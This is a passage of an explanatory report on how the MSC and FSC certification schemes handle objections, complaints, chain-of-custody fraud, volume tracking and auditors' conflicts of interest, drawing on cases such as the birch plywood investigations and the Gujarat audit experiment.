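Adjudicators have also been reluctant to replace a certifier's judgement with their own. In January 2013 Intertek Moody Marine recommended a certificate for the Russian pollock fishery in the Sea of Okhotsk. WWF objected, and so did the At-sea Processors Association, whose members catch pollock off Alaska and compete with the Russian fleet. WWF withdrew its objection in April, and the certifier later revised its scoring rationale. The adjudicator accepted the revision because the scoring was not "arbitrary or unreasonable", according to MSC's *Independent adjudicator issues final decision in Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery*. Under that test, two certifiers could score the same fishery differently and an adjudicator could accept both scores.

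### How often objections succeed

*A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian et al., 2013) counted 19 objections by conservation organisations and other groups, only one of which had stopped a fishery from being certified. It concluded that the MSC's principles were too lenient and left certifiers and adjudicators too much room for generous interpretation.

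MSC's own count, which dates from September 2019 or later, appears far more favourable. MSC counts objections in 46 completed assessments and says four out of five led to a change in the assessment. Adjudicators heard and dismissed just over a tenth of objections with no change to the assessment, and objectors withdrew another 5 per cent.

The two counts give similar rates for how often an objection stops a certificate. MSC says that objections kept two fisheries from being certified in its 46 assessments, or 4 per cent, and the other count is one in 19, or 5 per cent. The main disagreement is about whether smaller changes count as success.

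Some fisheries have agreed to change their practices after outsiders objected to their certification by the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC). Objectors feared that fishing gear in Chile's austral hake fishery would trap albatrosses. The fishery accepted recommendations that included snatch blocks, devices that pull cables under the water so that birds don't hit them, and it was certified with conditions in September 2019. In the North Sea, environmental groups withdrew their opposition to a brown shrimp fishery after it agreed to collect better data on accidental catch and do more to protect habitats. Neither dispute needed a formal hearing. But MSC doesn't say how many of the other changes made after objections affected fishing practices and how many only altered a score or the wording of a condition.

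Objectors also tend to choose fisheries with low scores and to attack those fisheries' lowest-scoring indicators. This makes sense because losing a few points matters most near 60 or 80. It also makes the low failure rate look worse, since very few fisheries fail even among these weaker candidates. But the weakest fisheries may have dropped out before anyone needed to object.

### Antarctic krill and the new process

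The Antarctic krill fishery has faced objections under both the old system and the new one. In the fishery's first assessment, the certifier, Moody Marine, ignored a risk assessment that scientists had published in 2009, when the certifier's work was nearly finished. Greenberg, who also adjudicated this case, called that a "serious procedural error". World Fishing reported that he asked the certifier to consider the study when scoring five of the 31 indicators then in use. Under the current rules, an objector who wanted to rely on such a late study would have to make sure the certifier received it before the assessment ended.

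The fishery's certificate came up for renewal again in 2026. Aker QRILL, a Norwegian company, takes about 60 per cent of all the krill caught, mainly for salmon feed. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of conservation groups, objected in March. *Antarctic Coalition Objects to MSC Certification of Antarctic Krill Fishery* cites growing pressure from industrial fishing and the effects of climate change. WWF lodged its own objection, and its *Mismanagement of Antarctic krill fishery putting whales at risk* (2026) argues that fishing concentrated in a few places endangers humpback whales and other animals that eat krill.

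*Antarctic Krill Fishery Behind Aker BioMarine's Krill Ingredients Recertified by the MSC* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that the fishery was recertified in November. ASOC still thought it should not have been, according to *La pesquería de kril antártico vuelve a obtener el sello de sostenibilidad* (El Tambor, 2026). The recertification came about eight months after the objections, while MSC had predicted two to three. The pilot was supposed to speed up the process, but this case took almost as long as the slowest ones under the old rules. It was not a typical case, since the fishery is large and had two prominent objectors, and some of the time may have gone on the certifier's last steps after the ruling.

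A delay keeps a new applicant waiting for its label, but a fishery seeking renewal can keep using the one it has. When Canadian conservation groups objected to the recertification of Alaska salmon in 2024, the fishery stayed certified during the process, according to MSC's *Alaska salmon fishery recommended for recertification following objections*. The adjudicator dismissed the objection, and Raincoast's *Dismissal of objection to Alaska salmon fishery ‘seriously undermines’ credibility* calls the certification misleading.

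### Complaining about an FSC company

An outsider can complain about an audit without having taken part in it. FSC encourages people to approach the company first and then its certifier. Under FSC's rules, the certifier has two weeks to reply with a plan of action and three months to investigate. An outsider who thinks the certifier handled the complaint badly can complain to ASI.

This route stays open as long as the company has its certificate, so the family can report felling it saw last week. But the family must first complain to the certifier, which awarded the certificate and depends on the company's fees. To agree with the family, the certifier may have to admit that its own auditor missed something. ASI is more independent, but it can only sanction the certifier, so the family might win its complaint to ASI and still have to wait for the certifier to act against the company.

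FSC has a separate procedure for serious wrongdoing. Under its Policy for Association, FSC can end its relationship with a company that is involved in any of the following:

- illegal logging or trade in illegal timber
- violations of traditional or human rights in forestry
- destruction of high conservation values, such as the habitat of rare species
- large-scale conversion of natural forest
- use of genetically modified trees
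- violations of the core conventions of the International Labour Organization

The policy covers the company's corporate group, including forests and mills that no certifier has visited. A company can't use one well-managed forest to keep the label while it clears another under a different name. Under the penalty, which FSC calls disassociation, the group loses all its FSC certificates.

The best-known European example is WWF Germany's complaint to FSC in late 2015 that Schweighofer, an Austrian timber group with large sawmills in Romania, was buying illegally cut Romanian timber. FSC appointed a panel to investigate, and in December 2016 FSC's board put Schweighofer on probation. Campaign groups thought this far too lenient. In February 2017, about 15 months after the complaint, the board cut ties with Schweighofer.

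The case shows that an outsider can get a large company expelled even when individual audits have found nothing wrong. But the outsider was WWF, which has its own investigators and lawyers and belongs to FSC's environmental chamber. Villagers in the Carpathians would have struggled to trace timber through several traders to a sawmill.

### Repairing the damage

FSC's Remedy Framework, in force since July 2023, is meant to provide redress to the people a company has harmed, which expelling the company does not do. A company that wants to end its disassociation must have independent experts assess the social and environmental harm it caused. It must then agree on remedies with the affected communities, carry them out and have an independent verifier check the results. The framework also covers the plantation companies that became eligible for certification after the vote in Bali.

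The remedy process has come late for the communities. FSC cut ties with APRIL, an Indonesian pulp and paper group, in 2013, and the two sides agreed to start the process only in November 2023. A community harmed before FSC cut ties had to wait over ten years for it to begin. The framework also depends on the company wanting its label back. A company that can sell all its pulp to buyers who don't care about FSC has no reason to take part.

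Some FSC members think these procedures need work. At the 2025 assembly in Panama, Motion 28 dealt with the integrity of the Remedy Framework and Motion 29 with how complaints are processed under the Policy for Association. FSC lists Motion 17 as "Certificate Holder Ombudsman", and judging by the title, the ombudsman would serve certified companies rather than their neighbours. People with a complaint who aren't FSC members can't read the full text of proposals to change how FSC would handle it.

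### How the two systems measure up

In 2011 the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under Principle 30, industry and multi-stakeholder schemes should ensure that effective grievance mechanisms are available. To be effective under Principle 31, a mechanism should, among other things, be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable and transparent, and its remedies should accord with human rights.

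FSC does better than MSC on access, since anyone can complain about an FSC company at any time. Principle 31 includes help for people who face barriers such as language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisals. MSC's early registration, short deadline and English requirement are barriers of this kind, even if each has an administrative reason. Under FSC, someone who works for the company, or lives on land it controls, may still be afraid to complain.

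MSC's pilot should reduce the cost of a challenge, since a village can more easily take part in a written investigation than in a hearing with lawyers. MSC could go further by waiving the fee for any community group, instead of making each one argue that its circumstances are exceptional. Under the Guiding Principles, complainants should also have reasonable access to expertise, but neither scheme routinely provides them with their own scientist or forester. In both schemes, this lack of expert help probably prevents more people from bringing challenges than any fee does.

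MSC's old procedure was arguably more independent than FSC's, because an adjudicator with no continuing role in supervising certifiers heard each case and gave public reasons. ASI now makes most of those decisions, which brings MSC closer to FSC's system. In the most serious FSC cases, a panel investigates but the board decides, and the members who elect the board include timber companies. The board changed its mind over Schweighofer, which may mean that it listens to criticism, or that other considerations influenced its first decision too much.

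MSC offers very little remedy. A successful objection can stop a certificate or add a condition, which may protect the village's fishing grounds in future, but it doesn't compensate anyone for fish already lost. FSC's Remedy Framework is much closer to the remedy described in the Guiding Principles, but it applies to only a few companies and has not yet produced results.

### When the standard itself is the problem

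Outsiders can't use any of these procedures to challenge the standard itself. An adjudicator can find that a certifier misread MSC's rules on threatened species, but not that the rules are too weak. MSC made this explicit in 2025, when it excluded objections to its standard, its policies and its criteria for which fisheries may apply.

MSC has a good argument for the exclusion. If one adjudicator could change a rule during a case, fisheries would face different standards depending on who had objected to them. A general review lets everyone comment, including the fisheries a change would affect.

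In practice, though, people who object to a certificate often object to the rule behind it. WWF wanted a review of the krill certificate until governments had agreed on more cautious management. This could mean that the certifier had scored the present management too generously, which an objection can address, or that MSC should demand better management from every fishery, which an objection can't address. Objectors therefore have good reason to present a disagreement with the standard as a disagreement about scores, and many will lose for that reason, however fair the adjudicator is. If Christian and colleagues are right that the principles are too lenient, fisheries that the critics think should fail would be certified even with a perfect objections process.

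Critics of a standard have to wait for its next review, and MSC's last one took years. MSC accepts complaints about itself only within three months of the event, and it excludes complaints about certifiers' decisions. At FSC, an outsider needs to find a member willing to propose a motion. Under the ISEAL code, an outsider who criticises the rules during a review can expect an answer, but it will come from the body that wrote the rules, and the outsider cannot appeal to an adjudicator.

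## How does a label stay attached to the right product?

Even if a forest deserves its certificate, a plank carrying its label may come from somewhere else. Certified oak looks the same as any other oak, so customers have to trust the records that track the wood from the forest. Both FSC and MSC rely on chain of custody to connect labelled products to certified sources.

### From forest to shop

The forest company sells its oak logs to the sawmill with an invoice that states an FSC claim and the company's certificate code. The sawmill looks up the code in FSC's public database, checks that the certificate is valid and covers oak logs, and records how much it bought. When it sells planks to a wholesaler, it issues the same kind of invoice. Every company that owns the wood needs its own certificate to pass the claim on, and a certifier normally audits each company once a year. The shop doesn't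 need a certificate if the planks arrive finished and labelled.

FSC's *2025 Annual Report* lists 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates and 1,678 forest-management certificates, a ratio of about forty to one. Certificate holders can trade certified wood without telling FSC how much. FSC told Mongabay, an environmental news outlet, that auditors review each trader's invoices every year, but forestry experts told the outlet that nobody routinely compares one trader's figures with another's.

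### Counting certified wood and fish

A sawmill can stack certified oak in its own corner of the yard. A chipboard mill that takes wood chips from fifty forests can't easily keep them apart, so FSC lets companies choose among three ways of counting:

- **Transfer.** The product keeps the claim of the wood that went into it. If a sawmill cuts 100 cubic metres of fully certified logs into 50 cubic metres of planks, it can sell all 50 as "FSC 100%".
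- **Percentage.** The claim states the certified share of the inputs. If a mill uses 80 tonnes of certified chips and 20 tonnes of other chips, it can sell all its board as "FSC Mix 80%". The share must be at least 70 per cent for the board to carry the label.
- **Credit.** The mill keeps an account of its certified inputs and labels a matching amount of its output. If 100 tonnes of chips make 90 tonnes of board and 80 tonnes of the chips had a certificate, the mill can sell 72 tonnes of board as "FSC Mix Credit". It sells the other 18 tonnes without that claim.

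In the last two methods, the remaining chips must be "controlled wood", FSC's term for uncertified wood that meets minimum conditions such as legal harvesting.

Under the credit method, a labeled board may contain little or no certified wood. The label means that the mill bought enough certified chips to cover that board. These purchases still send money to certified forests, and many mills would probably not bother with certification if they had to run separate production lines. But most shoppers would be surprised by how the method works. "FSC Mix" was the certificate at issue when Greenpeace International left FSC.

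MSC requires segregation. Suppose a processor buys 10 tonnes of certified cod and 20 tonnes of uncertified cod. It must store and fillet the two separately, perhaps by running the certified fish first thing in the morning on clean equipment. If the 10 tonnes yield 5 tonnes of fillets, only those 5 tonnes can carry the label. If a worker mixes the two, the processor can't label a third of the mixed batch as certified.

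With segregation, an auditor can also check the cold store, where the certified fish should be in a marked place. Credits exist only in an account, so an auditor has to check the account records.

### Buying 100 and selling 300

Suppose a trader buys 100 cubic metres of certified planks from the sawmill and 200 cubic metres of cheaper uncertified planks from someone else. It sells 100 cubic metres to each of three furniture makers and puts an FSC claim on all three invoices. When the auditor comes, the trader shows the auditor only the invoice for the first furniture maker.

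| Company | Certified wood bought | Certified wood sold | Result of its own audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader, on the invoices it shows | 100 m³ | 100 m³ | Passes, the books balance |
| Furniture maker A | 100 m³ | Up to 100 m³, as furniture | Passes, the supplier has a valid certificate |
| Furniture maker B | 100 m³ | Up to 100 m³, as furniture | Passes, for the same reason |
| Furniture maker C | 100 m³ | Up to 100 m³, as furniture | Passes, for the same reason |

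The furniture makers bought 300 cubic metres from a trader that had 100, but they may use three different certifiers, and no auditor has a reason to add up their purchases. Phil Guillery, FSC's director of system integrity until 2021, described the same gap to Holst in *Former FSC Integrity Director*. He said auditors would check whether a supplier had a certificate but not whether the volumes matched.

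A good auditor might still catch the trader by comparing its invoices with bank statements or by noticing too much wood in the warehouse. But certifiers could once waive the annual audit of a company with no certified purchases or sales, so a trader could avoid the audit by falsely declaring that it had sold no certified wood.

Volume tracking would work more like a bank account. The trader's balance rises to 100 when it buys from the sawmill and falls to zero when it sells to furniture maker A. The system rejects the sale to B because it would take the balance to minus 100. If the trader leaves that sale out of the system, B has no certified volume in its account and can't sell its tables with the claim. B then has a strong reason to ask the trader what went wrong.

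The method would still miss some frauds. If a forest manager overstates the harvest, the false volume enters the records at the start and all the later figures balance. A sawmill that gets 50 cubic metres of planks from 100 of logs, but reports 60, can add 10 cubic metres of other wood. Someone would still have to visit the forest and measure the sawmill's yield. The method also assumes that a company can't sell the same item twice, which is true of wood but not of software such as an AI model.

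### Eight blocked companies in the plywood trade

FSC doesn't have volume tracking for all its certificate holders, but ASI does a version of it by hand for selected products. In transaction verification, ASI asks the companies that trade a product to report their purchases and sales over a fixed period, then compares the buyers' and sellers' figures. FSC calls each exercise a "loop".

Birch was an obvious choice because demand for birch plywood stayed high after FSC withdrew from Russia in April 2022 and sanctions hit Russian timber. The worry was that uncertified birch, including Russian birch, would reach certified companies through countries such as Latvia, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and China.

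ASI began the first investigation in 2023. It covered 78 certificate holders and their transactions from July 2022 to June 2023, starting with traders and buyers and then moving back to their suppliers. ASI also carried out 12 assessments, some unannounced, at companies in five countries.

FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation* (2025) names the first four companies that FSC blocked. The evidence against three of them concerned sales they hadn't reported:

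- Petek, a Turkish plywood company, told its certifier that it had sold no FSC products from 2021 to 2023. Three certificate holders reported buying FSC plywood from it.
- Tianma Lvjian, a Chinese company, sold material with FSC claims to two certificate holders without having enough stock to cover the sales. It didn't report them to its certifier or to ASI.
- Xuzhou Aoxin, also Chinese, declared that it had no certified sales and no certified timber in storage. A trading partner confirmed that it had sold birch plywood with false claims.

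The fourth, Furuida, had close business ties with Xuzhou Aoxin and almost the same certification scope. FSC published no example of a false sale by Furuida, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case against it was.

FSC (2026) announced that it had blocked four more companies in May 2026. Xuzhou Discover had reported zero sales from 2020 to July 2024 while selling non-conforming plywood, and Xuzhou Huayu had done much the same. Xuzhou Shelter had sold plywood with false claims to Shelter Forest International, which, according to FSC, knew the claims were false. Xuzhou Shelter and Shelter Forest both refused to hand over transaction data.

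The Shelter case shows that comparing the buyer's and seller's reports of a sale can miss fraud, because the two can agree to lie and submit matching reports. Volume tracking would be more likely to catch this because it would also require the seller to show where its certified wood came from.

The eight companies are about a tenth of the 78 in the investigation. ASI chose the birch plywood trade because it looked risky, so this share is weak evidence about FSC as a whole. The true share in that trade may also be higher, because some companies gave up their certificates before the investigation ended and ASI couldn't trace the wood past them. In October 2025 FSC said it was still examining other companies.

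The investigation was slow. FSC blocked the last four companies almost three years after the end of the period ASI had examined, and by then much of the plywood had presumably been installed in kitchens.

### 665 companies and the question of Russian birch

The second investigation, which began in 2024, was much wider. FSC's *Preliminary Results of the Eurasia Birch Wood Panel Investigation* (2025) describes 3,436 transactions from 2023, reported by 665 certificate holders in 18 countries. All 665 holders physically handled certified material.

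About 74 per cent of the companies, or roughly 490, reported no purchases or sales of birch products. Many of these were in China, although FSC had heard from several sources that China was supplying a lot of birch. Some may have held a certificate without trading any birch that year. But other companies reported buying from suppliers that had declared zero sales, the same pattern that exposed Petek.

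ASI then looked more closely at eight groups of connected companies. It added nine brokers and traders that never handle the wood, and traced some panels back to forests in Ukraine, where FSC had suspended certificates in conflict zones.

FSC said in the final results that neither investigation had found evidence of certificate holders buying from Russian companies after April 2022. ASI did find older Russian wood still moving through the supply chain, which FSC does not treat as a breach. ASI also found companies that had falsified their traceability documents. Other companies had ended their certificates after the investigation began, "possibly" to avoid handing over data.

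Those last two findings weaken the first. The investigation relied mainly on what companies reported, and a company that had bought Russian birch would have been among the most likely to falsify its papers or leave. A certificate holder could also have bought Russian wood from a middleman in Kazakhstan without dealing with a Russian company. FSC's statement may well be accurate, but it doesn't show that Russian birch stayed out.

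Many of the errors were probably innocent. Some eastern European companies wrote "hardwood" where they should have named the species, and new employees often didn't know FSC's rules. But an investigator can't match birch purchases with birch sales if half the invoices list the wood only as "hardwood".

### What FSC changed afterwards

FSC no longer lets companies avoid audits by falsely declaring zero sales, at least where it saw the greatest risk. Certifiers must now audit each year every certificate holder in mainland China that deals in solid wood, veneer, wood panels or bamboo, even if the company reports no certified trade.

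Since January 2026, FSC's public database has listed companies that declared no FSC sales. A buyer of FSC-labelled plywood can look up the supplier, and if the supplier is listed for that period, either the label or the declaration is false. This is a sensible, inexpensive measure that also lets journalists and campaigners check. It won't catch the trader in the example above, who declared sales of 100 cubic metres but sold 300.

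FSC and ASI also opened an investigation into Siberian larch in 2026. FSC has some evidence that such efforts work. It found false claims about paulownia, a light wood common in snowboards, and from 2021 it required companies to trace the wood back to a certified forest. FSC (2025) says a second investigation in 2022 found only one company making false claims.

But FSC says its work on birch and other Eurasian timber has involved just over 800 certificate holders, a little more than one per cent of the number of chain-of-custody certificates. Peter Feilberg, who runs Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that certifies companies for FSC, told Mongabay that transaction verification covers "a very, very tiny share" of the volume in the system.

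### How common are false claims?

Guillery estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of FSC claims were false during his time there, and he has seen nothing since to suggest that the share has fallen. He ran FSC's anti-fraud work for ten years, so his view deserves some weight. But in the interview he doesn't explain how he reached the figure, and his job exposed him to the worst cases, which could have led him to overestimate. FSC called the estimate outdated and unsupported by verified evidence, but a senior FSC official told Mongabay anonymously that the true share was probably higher.

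Earthsight, the campaigning group that reported on the Bali assembly, estimated the value of fraud at $10 billion to $30 billion a year. Mongabay could not verify this estimate or Earthsight's figures for three individual cases ($100 million, $50 million and $100 million). Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025) lists Guillery's interview as a reference. If Earthsight used his percentage to calculate its total, the two estimates are not independent.

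Earthsight also points out that FSC-certified forest area has fallen by 30 per cent since Russia and Belarus left the system in 2022, while the number of companies licensed to handle FSC wood has risen by 37 per cent. FSC attributes the growth to demand. The mismatch is suspicious, but it is weak evidence because a company can hold a certificate and hardly use it, as many in the birch panel investigation apparently did.

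By Earthsight's count, outsiders apparently prompted nine of the ten fraud cases that FSC has confirmed on its website since 2017. FSC says that its oversight is proactive but gave Mongabay no examples, though it does say that it uncovered the snowboard problem itself. If Earthsight is even roughly right, FSC has depended on journalists and campaigners to find fraud, who have no access to company records and no duty to keep looking.

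The penalties can also be short. In October 2022 FSC blocked An Viet Phat, a large Vietnamese wood pellet producer, for false claims on large volumes. According to Earthsight, the block was supposed to last three and a half years, but the company returned after 14 months.

Nobody has published a reliable fraud rate for FSC-certified products. To measure one, ASI would have to trace a random sample of certified sales back to the forest. Transaction verification can't supply the rate because ASI picks products it already suspects. FSC is right that its critics haven't proved their figures, but FSC controls the data that could settle the question and hasn't published its own estimate.

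### Testing the wood and the fish

A laboratory can sometimes check a label without any paperwork. World Forest ID, an organisation that FSC helped to set up, tests wood to find out where it grew. In April 2025 it reported that 46 per cent of 52 certified samples had incorrect claims of origin. Some of the samples were certified by PEFC, a rival scheme. Earthsight calculated that between 36 and 55 per cent of the FSC samples must have had incorrect claims, depending on how many of the errors were PEFC's. Mongabay reports that experts thought the mislabelled birch probably came from Russia and Belarus.

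This fits badly with the reassuring part of FSC's birch results. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate for FSC as a whole, and birch was already a problem. But the tests examine the wood itself and don't rely on documents that can be falsified, so they are a useful check on companies' own reports.

MSC uses DNA tests to check whether the fish in a packet belongs to the species on the label. In *DNA barcoding validates species labelling of certified seafood*, Barendse and colleagues (2019), several of them MSC staff, tested 1,402 MSC-labelled products from 18 countries. They found the wrong species in 13, or just under 1 per cent. An earlier review of studies found an average mislabelling rate of about 30 per cent for seafood in general, but many of those studies probably targeted fish that sellers often substitute, so the comparison probably favours MSC.

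The low rate suggests that MSC's segregation rules work reasonably well against swapping species. It doesn't show that 99 per cent of the fish came from certified fisheries, because a species test can't detect whether a processor has used cod from an uncertified fleet. Wood tests have the same weakness. Earthsight notes that they can't distinguish certified birch from uncertified birch of the same species and origin. Someone still has to compare the volumes in those cases.

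### The votes on volume tracking

FSC has tried to track volumes before. Guillery's team built an Online Claims Platform to match transactions electronically, but companies objected to sharing their data. FSC never made the platform compulsory and retired it in 2019.

Its successor, FSC Trace, launched in May 2025, according to Wood Central's *Can Blockchain Stamp Out Fraud in Timber Supply Chains?* (2025). It uses a blockchain, a shared record in which nobody can change old entries unnoticed. This helps if a company tries to rewrite its sales records before an audit, but not if the original entries were false. FSC says it could use the platform for volume tracking, but Holst wrote in October 2025 that FSC was still testing it and that it wouldn't provide full volume control. FSC plans to make the platform compulsory only in supply chains it considers high-risk.

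Members first voted on a system for everyone at the Bali assembly in 2022. The proposal, listed as motion 30/2020 in FSC's *Motions Outcome*, failed. In Holst (2025), *Be brave, be part of the solution*, Ewan Brown of Kingfisher, the British home improvement retailer behind the idea, says it "flew through" the social and environmental chambers but "missed quorum by just a few votes" in the economic chamber. Mongabay reports that the economic chamber has voted down similar measures, which it can do with half its votes. FSC's list doesn't show whether this motion lacked a quorum or a majority in that chamber.

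The companies that would have to report their sales therefore had a veto over the reporting. Some of their objections were reasonable. A central record of every sale would reveal each company's customers, and a hacker or a competitor might get hold of it. A small sawmill would also have to enter every sale, even if it had never cheated anyone. WWF, which seconded the proposal in 2025, accepted that the system would add costs and "hassle" for certificate holders everywhere.

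Kingfisher rewrote the motion to meet these concerns. The new version began with a study of costs, data security and companies' needs, and allowed more time for the system itself. Brown also argued that smartphones and the European Union's law on deforestation-free products had made digital reporting normal. Guillery pointed to palm oil and textile schemes that already track volumes.

Members passed motion 30/2025 in Panama, but accounts of what they agreed to differ:

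- Before the vote, Mongabay saw a version that called for a study, with a separate vote on adopting the system at the 2028 assembly. Earthsight wanted to remove that second vote, which earlier versions of the motion hadn't included.
- After the vote, Robinson (2025), in *FSC General Assembly 2025*, described an assessment followed by a roadmap with a target date of 2030. Robinson heads a certifier, Soil Association Certification. Under the planned system, every company would report each sale, and the buyer would confirm it with a "digital handshake".
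- Tree Frog Creative's *FSC Passed Motion to Control False Claims for FSC Products* (2025) quotes a much stronger text, under which FSC "shall" phase in the requirement, with full implementation by 2030.
- FSC's annual report says that members agreed "to evaluate the potential adoption" of a system for all certificate holders and to outline a process for further discussion with them.

The stronger text is probably an earlier draft. Tree Frog's headline resembles the motion's old title, "Control on False Claims on FSC Products", which the proposers replaced with one that begins "A roadmap". FSC's wording leaves the decision open, so members will most likely vote again in 2028. However, no account written after the assembly mentions that date, and FSC shows the adopted text only to members.

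If so, the economic chamber will get another chance to block volume tracking, and meeting the 2030 target depends on its consent. In June 2026, FSC (2026) still described its defences against false claims as audits, site and sample assessments, risk assessments and transaction verification.

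## Who checks the auditors, and do certified forests and fisheries do better?

Volume tracking could show that a plank came from a certified forest, but not that the forest deserved its certificate. An auditor has to visit the forest to judge that, and the forest company chooses and pays the auditor's employer.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

The company that manages the oak forest can ask several certifiers for a quote. They all award the same label, so the company's customers have no reason to care which one it picks. The company does care, because it must correct the violations an auditor reports to keep its certificate. A certifier known for finding fault may lose business to a more lenient one, even if nobody takes a bribe.

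Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, estimated the strength of this effect. She studied forests in the Americas and large parts of Asia that held an FSC certificate for at least one year between 2015 and 2019. She used FSC's published audit reports to count the violations each certifier had found, and surveyed forest managers about the fees they paid.

Raw violation counts could mislead because badly run forests may choose different certifiers from well-run ones. Isman adjusted for this as far as her data allowed. Other things being equal, the least rigorous certifier reported about a third as many violations as the most rigorous. On average, forest companies were willing to pay over $4,000 more, about 40 per cent of the average certification fee, for a certifier that reported one standard deviation fewer violations.

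These figures come from a model of how companies choose certifiers, and no company told Isman that it was paying for leniency. She also found that companies would pay a similar amount to stay with their current certifier, so they shop around less. But ASI also treats leniency as a risk, and FSC's *New public guidance from ASI on strengthening integrity in certification practices* mentions internal pressures at certifiers that lead to "easy audits".

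### What ASI does about it

To get ASI's approval, a certifier signs a contract with ASI, shows that it has the management system FSC requires, and undergoes on-site audits.

After that, ASI checks the certifier's work in the field in two main ways. In a witness audit, often called a shadow audit, an ASI assessor watches the certifier's auditor at work. ASI can also visit a certified company and compare its own findings with the certifier's report.

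Isman found that an inspection by ASI was associated with about twice as many reported violations. Some of this could be because ASI picks audits where it expects problems, although she controlled for many features of the forest and the audit. Auditors know when ASI is watching them, and if the rest of the increase comes from a change in their behaviour, they can find far more violations than they normally report. The oak forest's file may then look clean mainly because no ASI assessor came that year.

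ASI applies escalating penalties to certifiers that perform badly. According to FSC (2026), it suspended one in December 2024 after finding evidence of "ghost audits", presumably audits that the certifier recorded but never carried out. Observing audits doesn't catch that kind of fraud, so ASI also has to check records and visit companies without the certifier.

FSC says most certifiers meet or exceed its requirements. It also reports that ASI has found fewer major faults at certifiers over the past decade, and takes this as a sign of improvement. But during the same period, ASI began concentrating its checks where it sees the most risk, which can change the number of faults it finds even if certifiers behave exactly as before. FSC concedes that certifiers' handling of disputes still needs attention. This matters to the family beside the oak forest, which has to take its complaint to the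 certifier first.

### Who checks ASI?

FSC set up ASI in 2005 as a wholly owned subsidiary. FSC now calls ASI its "assurance partner", and doesn't mention ownership in its 2026 account of the relationship. ASI's money comes from the fees certifiers pay for accreditation and from contract work for FSC and other schemes.

The certifiers pay ASI, much as forest companies pay the certifiers, but a certifier can't take its FSC business to a more lenient accreditation body because FSC uses only one. ASI has less reason to please the certifiers than to please FSC. FSC needs a credible label, but it also earns fees from certificate holders and may not welcome a suspension that puts hundreds of certificates in doubt.

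FSC reviews ASI's performance every year against indicators such as the number of assessments completed and the faults found at each certifier. It also asks certifiers and others what they think of ASI. ISEAL, the association of sustainability schemes, audits ASI from outside. FSC lists the topics it reviews, but its account gives no scores, so an outsider can't tell whether ASI met its targets.

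In 2022, FSC's members passed motion 31, which called for binding requirements on how FSC and ASI work together. FSC began to develop the procedure for this in December 2025.

In a separate chapter of her thesis, Isman uses game theory to examine when accreditation helps. In her model, it can help only if buyers are sophisticated enough or accreditation is compulsory, and accreditation bodies should not be profit-maximising companies. FSC makes accreditation compulsory, which matters because few people who buy wood have heard of ASI.

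### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the conflict of interest comes from audits of factory pollution in India. Gujarat required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. As with FSC, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules. The other 240 carried on as before. For the first group, the researchers made several changes at once:

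- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so a few dishonest firms or poor equipment are unlikely to explain the old results.

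Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. Honest audits presumably had this effect because they let the regulator identify and punish the worst offenders.

The experiment's main weakness is that it tested several changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the re-checks, or how much the central pool added.

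### What a label could copy

| Change in Gujarat | FSC's present system | What copying it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company chooses its certifier | ASI would draw a certifier from those with the right languages and expertise, which would be harder where few operate |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | The company pays a price it agrees with the certifier | FSC would set audit fees by size and risk, and collect them. It already charges a median-sized forest $55 to $160, by Isman's figures |
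| Random re-checks | ASI assesses each certifier every year and focuses on risk | ASI would revisit a random sample of forests soon after their audits, without telling certifiers which ones |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Nothing similar | FSC would need findings that two auditors could measure in the same way |

The re-checks would be the easiest to adopt because ASI already has the assessors and the authority. They would also give FSC a public estimate, which it now lacks, of how often ordinary audits miss serious faults.

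Paying auditors for accuracy would suit only the parts of a forest audit that a second auditor can check by repeating a measurement, such as the size of a stump or the width of a strip of trees beside a stream. A worker who is afraid of losing his job may give two auditors quite different answers to the same question.

No scheme owner can make audits compulsory by law, as they were for plants in Gujarat. The oak forest's owner can at any time escape an honest auditor by giving up its FSC certificate.

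### What FSC's own study found

Before the 2025 assembly, Earthsight, Greenpeace and other groups wrote an open letter asking FSC to test alternatives, such as changing auditors regularly or ending direct payment. They wrote that FSC's own study had found that relations between clients and auditors compromise the quality of audits, according to Holst's summary of the letter in *Without traceability, FSC risks becoming irrelevant*.

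The summary doesn't name the study, but it is probably the report FSC commissioned after motion 61 of 2017, on the integrity and credibility of audits. According to FSC's figures, the motion had 83 per cent support overall and at least 65 per cent in every chamber.

FSC doesn't appear to have published the report, but Earthsight, which saw it, says it acknowledged that the payment system posed a threat and recommended more research into "how deep and how widespread certification integrity issues may be". If this is the study the letter summarizes, it identified a risk but didn't measure how often that risk leads to a bad audit, and the letter makes it sound more conclusive than it was.

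FSC discussed the report at its virtual meeting in 2021 and left the question open. It said that few companies might take up a new payment system and that certification would cost more. Isman's estimates are therefore better public evidence of the problem than anything FSC has released.

### Should companies still choose their auditors?

Campaigners have suggested several ways to break the financial link between forest companies and their certifiers. World Rainforest Movement published a proposal for companies to sign their contracts with FSC, which would then hire the certifier. Earthsight's *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform* (2021) suggested escrow accounts, in which a third party holds the company's fee and pays the certifier.

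Escrow would stop a company from withholding payment because it disliked the result. But if the company still chose its certifier, the certifier would want to please it to get the next contract. Taking away that choice is therefore more important than putting the fee in escrow. California also had to set a payment rule in its 2026 law on AI auditors.

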